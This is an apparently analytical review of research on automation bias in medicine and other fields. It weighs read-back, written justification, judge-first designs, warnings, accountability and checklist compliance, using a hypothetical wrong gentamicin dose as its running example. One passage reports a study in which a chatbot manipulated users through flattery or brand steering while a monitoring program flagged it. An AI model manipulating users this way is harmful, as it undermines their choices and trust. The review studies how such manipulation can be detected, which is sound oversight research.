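Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, those who wrote reasons spent about three minutes longer, or 22 seconds per suggestion. If doctors wrote reasons for 500 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and their catch rate also rose by 24 percentage points, they would spend about three extra hours and catch 12 more errors, or 15 minutes per extra error. The time per extra error would probably be higher in practice, because half of the students' suggestions were flawed, and doctors who met a flaw in only one in ten would have less reason to keep looking.

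Tao and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on each decision. Their results suggest that time alone may not be enough. Students who wrote reasons and still accepted everything took a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who wrote nothing (121 seconds). But those who wrote reasons presumably spent much of that time typing, and they may have been the least interested in the task, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

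People who are asked for reasons might also suspect that something is wrong. If that suspicion had only made students warier, they should have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't. But it could still have prompted them to check the suggestions more carefully.

The students also had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected the advice, so neither choice saved them any writing. If a hospital asked doctors for reasons only when they accepted advice, rejecting it would be quicker. Some prescribing software asks for reasons only when doctors override its advice, which makes accepting it easier.

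### How good the reasons were

Many of the reasons were poor. Among students who accepted flawed suggestions, the most common kind was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, like the student who accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some students gave the same short reason repeatedly, such as "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions.

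Students often rejected a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Only 14 of the 64 mentioned factual errors in the made-up theory or its references. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. They were right to reject it, but they would have rejected a genuine theory for the same reasons. A doctor who rejects advice because it conflicts with their plan will likewise catch some errors but turn down some good advice.

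More students, 22 of the 64, spotted the illogical interpretation. They could find that flaw by reading the suggestion carefully, but to recognize the made-up theory they had to look it up or know the subject. Tao and colleagues say that justification lets students apply what they know but doesn't necessarily make up for gaps in their knowledge. The outdated kidney result is more like the made-up theory, because nothing in the recommendation itself looks wrong.

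### Explaining AI-written code before using it

The closest example of a locked "accept" button comes from a programming study. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) had 78 novice programmers build a small web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used an AI model freely, and a third could insert the AI's code only after typing an explanation of how it worked.

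A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and the button stayed locked until the score reached 3. "I added a button so that when you click it the course is added" would score 1, because it only describes what the user sees. To score 3, the participant had to explain cause and effect, for example that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it updates the list, so that the two always match. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another try.

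Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average. In 62% of the rejected explanations, or more than a third of all attempts, they only repeated their request to the AI or the names in the code. Many people therefore begin by repeating, even when asked to explain, and a system that accepted any answer would have let them stop there.

After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan took the AI away, broke part of each participant's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. Of the 26 people in each group, 16 succeeded among those who had explained the code, 6 among those who had used the AI freely and 18 among those who had worked without it. The explainers had taken about 16 minutes longer to build the application (65 minutes instead of 48), and their programs worked about equally well.

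The wording of the question may explain much of this large difference. Participants were asked on the locked screen how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program keeps track of. Sankaranarayanan later introduced a fault in that part of the program. Of the explainers who repaired it, 64% said the locked screen was the only reason they knew where to look. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking about the component most likely to fail than for asking people to explain things in general.

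The participants also knew that something was broken, whereas a doctor looking at a wrong recommendation doesn't know it is wrong. The experiment didn't measure whether explaining the code led anyone to refuse bad code.

Some people adopt such a rule for themselves. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the six free users who managed the repair had asked the AI for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times among those who failed. People who choose to ask may be more careful, so forcing everyone to explain might not bring the rest up to their level.

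### Comparing repetition with restatement

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing repetition with explanation. The researchers assigned 82 programming students to eight ways of working with AI-written code. One group had to retype every line before using the code, another had to answer questions about what parts of it did, and a third could use it immediately. All the students later wrote similar programs without AI.

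Retyping the code took 1,033 seconds per task, compared with 596 for using it immediately, and the researchers list retyping among the techniques associated with lower performance. Some students said retyping made them notice small details, but others called it tedious or repetitive. Most students who answered questions felt they understood the code better, though one complained of learning "just little bits of it". With about ten students in each group, none of the differences in later scores was statistically significant.

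In a second study, 42 students tried an improved technique that had them predict what the code would do and then explain its purpose. This technique took nearly three times as long as using the code, and their later scores were not significantly better.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested restatement more directly. In the study, 85 people, mostly students, each used one of four versions of an AI assistant. One version answered a question, asked the user to explain the answer in their own words, and then corrected any misunderstanding. On a task about understanding a concept, its users scored 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for users of an ordinary assistant. After correction for multiple comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

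The people who restated the answers were also less confident in their understanding, rating it 4.32 out of 5, while users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs 4.65 despite scoring lower. If restating makes people more aware of what they don't understand, it could lead a doctor to ask for help. But the ordinary assistant gave longer answers, which may have affected both scores and confidence.

One participant scrolled back up to the AI's answer to check that they had understood it. Checking against the answer is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, but it would only confirm the AI's own mistakes. Neither Eleftheriou and colleagues nor Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured whether restating helped people reject wrong advice.

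### What speaking and explaining do by themselves

Japanese train drivers point at each signal and call out what it shows. In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested this habit on a button-pressing task. People pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed, and 0.38% when they did both.

Speaking alone therefore cut the errors by more than half. But these errors were slips, in which people knew the right action and did something else. Calling out might stop a doctor from opening the wrong patient's record or clicking the wrong dose. It is much less likely to help when the program's recommendation is wrong and the doctor follows it.

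A train driver also points at the signal itself. The equivalent for the gentamicin dose would be to point at this morning's kidney result in the chart and read it aloud.

The psychologist Colin MacLeod and colleagues found that people remember words they have read aloud better than words they have read silently, a result they called the production effect. The effect is strongest when people say only some of the words aloud, probably because those words stand out from the rest. A doctor who recites a whole recommendation may therefore remember the crucial part less well than one who says only that part.

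Putting something into one's own words may help memory further. AHRQ describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. It warns that clinicians who leave their notes to an AI scribe may recall less about their patients. Both effects concern later memory, but the doctor has to judge the advice before accepting it.

The self-explanation effect is closer to judgement. In 1989, Chi and colleagues reported that students who explained worked examples to themselves were better at solving problems later. Eleftheriou and colleagues attribute the benefit to learners noticing gaps in their knowledge and connecting new ideas. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues found that learners prompted to explain did about half a standard deviation better on average.

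In most of that research, however, the material was correct, so a learner who couldn't explain a step hadn't yet understood it and needed to keep working at it. A doctor who can't explain a step in an AI recommendation may have found an error, but could just as easily assume that the recommendation is based on something the doctor doesn't know.

### Having to answer to someone

Explaining may also work because another person will hear the explanation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied automation in simulated cockpits, wanted to know whether making people accountable would reduce automation bias.

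The bias in these experiments was strong. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes students who flew simulated flights with an automated aid. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

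Excessive trust doesn't explain this very well. The students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They had better information in front of them and knew it was better, but still followed the aid's instructions. A doctor could likewise follow a wrong AI recommendation even with the correct kidney result elsewhere on the screen.

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed accountability as a remedy. In a larger experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people were less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions, or to miss problems it failed to report, when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*,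 Wilkins notes that Shah and Bliss found similar benefits in 2017.

In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, telling professional pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Doctors, like pilots, already answer for their decisions, so a hospital might gain less from extra accountability than the experiments with students suggest.

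Wilkins tested whether accountability works when nobody in authority is in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in scores and how many resources they shared, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. People who think nobody is recording anything may try less hard than usual, which would exaggerate the effect of expecting an interview. The game also didn't test whether players could catch wrong advice.

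The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. According to Wilkins's summary of a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. If a doctor knows that the consultant likes to follow the program, the easiest way to prepare for the consultant's questions is to agree with the program.

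### Whether people will invent reasons

A doctor who has already decided to accept the advice may invent a reason for it. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice the switch, and many went on to give reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

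The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment were just as able to defend bad advice. They accepted flawed suggestions about 105 times and wrote a justification each time. Seven of those who accepted the wrong structure for a proposal simply repeated the AI's claim that it would improve flow, readability or organisation. A hospital that took any written reason as proof of a check would have counted all of these suggestions as checked.

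However, students accepted far fewer of the flawed suggestions when they gave reasons, which is the opposite of what would happen if inventing reasons had mainly made them more attached to the AI's suggestions. Some students probably talked themselves into bad suggestions, but more seem to have looked again or found that they had no good reason to give.

The order of the steps may decide which of these happens. Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to defend a decision if they learn that they must justify it only after committing to it. The students knew while they were still choosing that they would have to justify their choices. A hospital that asks doctors for reasons only after they click "accept" is likely to collect more invented ones. Asking doctors for their reasoning before they see the AI's answer would guard against this even more than asking just before they click.

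The wording of the question can also help. A doctor asked "Why is this dose right?" is likely to give reasons for the dose, and the program has already supplied some. To answer "What was her latest kidney result, and when did the lab take the sample?", the doctor has to give a fact from the chart that may count against the dose. It is easy to give a vague reason, but a doctor would have to lie to make up a test result, and software could check the answer against the record. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people became better at spotting faulty reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. That experiment didn't involve reading anything back, so the wording suggested here still needs testing.

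Even a poor reason can help someone reviewing the decision later. If a doctor's only recorded reason for accepting a gentamicin dose is "seems reasonable", a pharmacist who reads it can see that the doctor didn't mention the patient's kidney function. A verbatim read-back doesn't reveal this omission, because the wrong dose sounds as convincing as the right one.

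## Judging first and flagging doubtful cases

Judging first is one of several alternatives to read-back. A doctor who has to write down a gentamicin dose before seeing the program's advice can't copy it, so they have to look up the patient's kidney function and would probably find that morning's result.

| Alternative | In the gentamicin case | How it might expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The doctor records a dose, then sees "400 mg" | The doctor's own dose is lower |
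| Wait | The program shows its advice after 30 seconds | The doctor opens the chart in the meantime |
| Ask for the advice | The advice stays hidden until the doctor clicks a button | The doctor has already begun to think about the dose |
| Warning | "This kidney result is seven days old" | The doctor looks for a newer result |

Judging first, waiting and asking are all forms of cognitive forcing. They change when the doctor thinks, but unlike some warnings, they add no facts about the patient.

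### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where clinicians have used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules such as excluding an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the photographs and a harmless one in the rest.

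Each participant answered two sets of 12 scored questions, using a different version of the tool for each set. One version had no AI, and some showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing versions showed the suggestion only after people chose an answer, waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button, depending on the version.

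| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI and explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing therefore cut overreliance by a quarter. But people did much better on the questions the AI got wrong when they had no AI, and forcing hardly changed their accuracy overall. The AI was wrong on three questions in each set of 12. The published averages suggest that forcing added about 0.6 correct answers on those three, but accuracy on the other nine fell from roughly 72% to 67%, a loss of about 0.5 correct answers that nearly offset the gain. That fall may be due to chance, or forcing may have made people a little more suspicious of good advice.

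The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that committing to an answer worked better than waiting 30 seconds. A doctor with 60 recommendations in a shift would also spend half an hour waiting, compared with about 13 minutes for read-backs.

Participants rated the forcing versions as significantly more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. Across all the versions with AI, people who trusted and liked their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its procedure based on doctors' preferences could easily pick a less effective one.

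Buçinca and colleagues also looked at *need for cognition*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as a stable trait reflecting how willing people are to think hard when they don't have to. They concluded that forcing mostly helped people who scored high on this trait. In the high-scoring half of the sample, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

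The two halves differed less than this suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the other half. The difference was clearer for the complete answer, which included the replacement ingredient, where the share rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6%. People with a high need for cognition gained more from forcing, but they liked and trusted the forcing versions significantly less than the ordinary ones.

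### Physicians working with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first on a medical task. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each listened to 40 heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The AI's stated accuracy was 96%, but the researchers made it deteriorate. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

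Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half classified the sound themselves, saw the AI's answer, and could then replay the sound and change their minds.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last, where the judge-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which people caught the AI's errors.

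These results don't show that judging first does harm. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but they hardly differed over the whole experiment, so the judge-first group had probably done slightly better earlier on. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse for the judge-first group to 2 points better, so judging first probably didn't help much when the AI was at its worst.

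The judge-first group's first answers also show how accurate people were without help. That accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks. Once the AI began to fail, people were more accurate before seeing its advice than after, so they must have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

In the three-factor model, these participants had attended to the sound and could see that their answer conflicted with the AI's, but they failed at the last factor, acting on the conflict. Read-back is mainly meant to improve attention, so it would not have addressed this problem.

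Most participants did not realise that the AI was failing. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said so, eight from the judge-first group and ten from the AI-first group. Yet in the last block the AI had contradicted the judge-first group's own answers more than half the time.

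Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI got worse, the judge-first group became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The advertised 96% may have led them to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

Given what they had read, this would have been quite reasonable. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the physician is wrong, or the reverse:

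P(AI right, given disagreement) = (0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 0.89

A physician who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer to the AI. Thinking more about the sound won't change that unless it makes the physician much surer of the answer. To overrule the AI, the physician needs a reason to think it is unreliable on this particular case.

The experiment can't easily separate the effects of the AI's reliability from the effects of time, because the AI always deteriorated in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify, because unassisted accuracy held up, but it might have made people doubt their own judgement. An AI that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also an extreme example,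 since a real fault might affect only some patients or come and go.

### Other forcing steps

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI (Vejandla and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026). Forcing failed here too. None of the three forcing steps reduced the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

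Bias may be especially hard to expose with forcing steps. A recommendation that overstates one patient's risk can look sensible, and the error may become visible only when someone compares many patients, so thinking harder about a single case would do little to reveal it. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, also reports that some research has found forcing steps can make automation bias worse.

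Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing steps for AI-assisted writing in an online experiment with 214 people. In each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. One group then worked out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted errors.

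People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who asked "what if". But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so these results don't show that either exercise reduced overreliance.

In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of accurate feedback than people with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45), even though their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The adjusted analysis reverses the unadjusted ranking of all four groups, and it suggests that people were more accurate on the faulty plans, when the unadjusted figures show the opposite. These reversals may have occurred because the analysis counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, looking for assumptions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback.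 As published, the two analyses conflict, and the experiment is weak support for either exercise.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people as they worked, and one session shows how the exercise might help. The participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that the task didn't contain. Similarly, a doctor who is asked "What is the program assuming about her kidneys?" might answer "that last week's result still holds", and then check whether it does.

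Participants' opinions again did not match the results. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination had no significant effect on overreliance.

### Warnings about particular cases

If people mostly fail to act because they can't tell when the AI is unreliable, a warning might help more than another step, but much depends on what the warning contains. One of the ordinary versions Buçinca and colleagues tested showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. People did not do significantly better with it than with the explanation alone.

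Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a particular choice, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without warnings, and 53.7% when a warning appeared as soon as the program detected manipulation.

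Another group had to write a reply to each warning, and followed 63.0%. That rate didn't differ significantly from the rates with no warnings or with warnings alone. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect of writing, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment in which students who wrote reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions. A briefing on manipulative tactics before the conversation didn't significantly reduce compliance either.

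The monitoring program's judgements matched the researchers' script only about 80% of the time, so a warning system evidently doesn't have to be perfect to influence people. But the compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether the warnings also made people reject good ones.

General warnings may help in a different way. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. A warning about AI error made them less likely to carry the AI's mistakes into those later decisions. But such a warning doesn't identify which of a doctor's 60 recommendations that day is wrong. The students who judged AI suggestions without giving reasons had seen a similar notice and still accepted 65% of the flawed ones.

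A program can also describe the case and leave the decision to the user. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI instead gave a flag that described the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

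This setting resembles the one in which Vejandla and colleagues found that forcing failed, so changing what the AI displays may work in some cases where adding steps for the user doesn't. An experiment would need to test both to be sure. In the gentamicin case, the program could display "kidney function was normal seven days ago" instead of "give 400 mg".

### The traffic-light trial

Qazi and colleagues' first randomised trial showed that wrong advice could mislead even physicians with AI training. Their second, reported in 2026, is the most relevant evidence on warnings for doctors. It involved 72 physicians. The intervention group saw a cue about the AI's accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

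The true benefit could therefore range from slight to substantial. The intervention combined the cue with the traffic light, so the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

The traffic light gave physicians new information about the case, which no read-back can do, because repeating a diagnosis adds nothing to what the physician knows about the patient. A red light indicates that the AI's answer is less trustworthy than usual, and that can change whether the physician should accept it. If a red light means that the AI is right only half the time on similar cases, and the other assumptions stay the same, then the AI is right in only 25% of its disagreements with the physician who classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, rather than 89%. That physician should now usually keep their own answer.

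But a warning based on other models can expose a mistake that one model makes alone and still miss a mistake that they all make. If all of them receive last week's kidney result, they will probably all recommend 400 mg, and the light will be green. A simple rule that compares the date of the result with the latest entry in the record would do better here.

Doctors could even become less careful when a recommendation carries no warning. Suppose again that 50 of 500 recommendations are wrong and that doctors catch 12 of them (24%) without any warnings. Suppose also that they catch 60% of the wrong recommendations that carry a warning. The table shows how many wrong recommendations they catch in total if the warnings are good or poor, and if doctors do or don't relax when there is no warning. All the inputs are invented.

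| Wrong recommendations that carry a warning | Catch rate for those without one | Errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 24% | 24.6 |
| 35 | 5% | 21.8 |
| 10 | 24% | 15.6 |
| 10 | 5% | 8 |

Warnings that cover a large share of wrong recommendations are worth having even if doctors stop checking almost everything else. If the warnings miss too many errors, patients are worse off than with no warnings unless doctors keep checking the cases that aren't flagged. A hospital should therefore measure what share of wrong recommendations its warnings cover before it shows doctors a green light.

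### What to expect from read-back

Reading back a recommendation takes less thought than judging first, because the doctor doesn't have to work out an answer. If physicians who had already reached the right answer still gave it up, a doctor who has only repeated the AI's answer seems even less likely to resist it. On this evidence, a word-for-word read-back with no listener would catch few errors of judgement, such as a misread scan or a doubtful diagnosis.

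The inference is weaker for a case like the gentamicin dose. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had only their own impression to weigh against the AI's answer, with no other information about the patient that might have settled the question. A doctor who finds this morning's kidney result has a laboratory number, which is much easier to defend than an impression when a program with a good reputation disagrees. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph again, which may partly explain why forcing reduced their overreliance.

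A read-back can also require the doctor to read out facts from the chart, such as the newest kidney result and its date. This gives the doctor new information about the case, much as a warning would. This kind of read-back is more like the traffic light than a 30-second wait, so the failures of cognitive forcing are weaker evidence against it. But the doctor still has to open the chart, whereas a warning appears automatically.

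None of these experiments involved speaking to a colleague. A colleague who had also heard a murmur might have encouraged a wavering physician to keep the right answer. But one who had read that the AI was 96% accurate could just as easily have encouraged the physician to accept the AI's answer.

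## How required checks become ritual

Most of the experiments on AI advice lasted a single session, but a hospital that adopted read-back would ask doctors to do it every day for years. Over that time, people can keep performing a check without paying attention to what they are checking.

Read-backs become ritual partly because errors are rare. Suppose a doctor reads back 60 recommendations a shift, 1% of them are wrong, and the doctor catches 24% of the wrong ones. Over 20 shifts, the doctor reads back 1,200 recommendations, 12 of them wrong, and catches about three. The other 1,197 read-backs change nothing. The doctor may never learn of the nine missed errors, because a patient whose kidneys fail after a severe infection might have got worse anyway. A doctor who stopped thinking about the words would notice hardly any difference from day to day.

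Repetition also makes the words easier to say without thinking. Someone who has said "normal kidney function" a thousand times can say it while planning the next task.

Adding a second person doesn't always help, because each may rely on the other. Suppose two people each catch 60% of errors when working alone. If they stayed as careful when working together and caught errors independently, they would catch 84% between them. But if each relaxed because the other was there, and caught only 35%, together they would catch 58%, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

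### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team pauses to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic (the sign-in), before the first incision (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the operating room (the sign-out). They confirm facts such as the patient's identity and discuss what might go wrong.

In 2009, the team that had helped WHO develop the checklist reported early results from about 8,000 patients in eight cities. After hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

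The Canadian province of Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010, it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals. At each, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with another starting three months after.

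| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Unplanned returns to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% |

The small falls in deaths and complications could both be due to chance. Unplanned returns to surgery fell significantly, but blood clots in the deep veins became significantly more common. Urbach and colleagues tested many kinds of complication, so a few differences in either direction are not surprising.

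Meanwhile, the hospitals were reporting almost perfect compliance. After June 2010, they said they had used the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

### What observers saw

Reports like these can be very inaccurate. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 operations in a gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen. They compared what staff said aloud with the patients' records, where a nurse ticks off each item on a local 28-item version of the checklist.

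| Phase | Items said aloud on video | Items ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 57% | 92% |
| Whole checklist | 47% | 89% |

The team skipped the sign-out in nine of the 45 operations, but the records showed a sign-out in 93% of operations, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs did not take place when they should have. The time-out has eight items, but the median time-out lasted 42 seconds and the shortest about 12. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing during the checks.

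Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a surgeon who silently checked the patient's position would have counted as skipping that item. But the staff had agreed to the recording, and people who know they are on camera probably follow a checklist more closely than usual. The results also come from a single room.

The gap also appears outside Copenhagen. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found, from 854 direct observations at ten hospitals, that staff often did not fully comply. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist; Systematic Review* covers 13 studies. Teams began the checklist more than 90% of the time, but how much of it they completed varied widely,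 and they did worst on the sign-out.

A locked "accept" button would at least record accurately what the doctor had said, though not whether the doctor had thought about it.

### Whether poor implementation explains the weak results

Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped develop the WHO checklist, replied to the Ontario study in a guest post on the blog The Incidental Economist. He argued that many Ontario surgical teams were probably not using the checklist, and compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. British hospitals had also reported near-universal adoption, but observers there saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

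Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health also doubted the Ontario figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist reported under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) blamed staff's poor adherence to individual checklist items at a children's hospital on the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

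Gawande also pointed to hospitals that had put more work into introducing the checklist. Across 74 US Veterans Affairs hospitals that introduced it with a one-day team training course, deaths fell by 18% compared with other hospitals. The decline took three months to begin and continued for a year, so the Ontario study, which stopped six months after each hospital introduced its checklist, might have missed much of the benefit. But the training could have saved lives without the checklist. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original WHO study, the studies with large effects all combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer checklist.

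Gawande also objected that the Ontario study was too small. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But it does rule out a reduction close to the 47% found in the WHO study, at least for checklists as Ontario's hospitals actually used them. Gawande noted that many of the patients, such as those having eye surgery, had almost no risk of dying. Among patients who stayed in hospital, whose risk was much higher, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be chance.

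Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with those whose teams didn't doesn't settle whether it prevents deaths. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues describe, teams completed it fully in 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for those patients and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't complete it at all. A checklist is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of deaths. Teams probably skip it most often in desperate emergencies, when the patient is already more likely to die.

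Researchers still disagreed in 2019 about whether the WHO surgical safety checklist saves lives. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Gawande maintained that it does so around the world, while Urbach and Dimick thought there wasn't enough evidence to be sure.

The Ontario study and the studies of more successful programmes address partly different questions. Surgeons can learn little from the Ontario study about whether a properly performed checklist helps. But a health ministry deciding whether to require a checklist can't count on every hospital having an enthusiastic leader and time for training, so for that decision, poor implementation is part of the result. A hospital considering mandatory read-back is in much the same position. It should expect results closer to Ontario's unless it is prepared to pay for the training and follow-up that the more successful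 programmes had.

### Nurses checking each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the drug. Suppose a nurse has drawn up gentamicin for a child. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare answers. In a *primed* check, the first nurse says something like "that's 2 ml of gentamicin, all right?" and the second nurse looks at the syringe and agrees.

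In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. To find errors, a reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check, where policy required one | Doses | Share |
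|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was very high, but the nurses almost never did the kind of check that gives a second opinion. Errors were not significantly less common when nurses double-checked these doses (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

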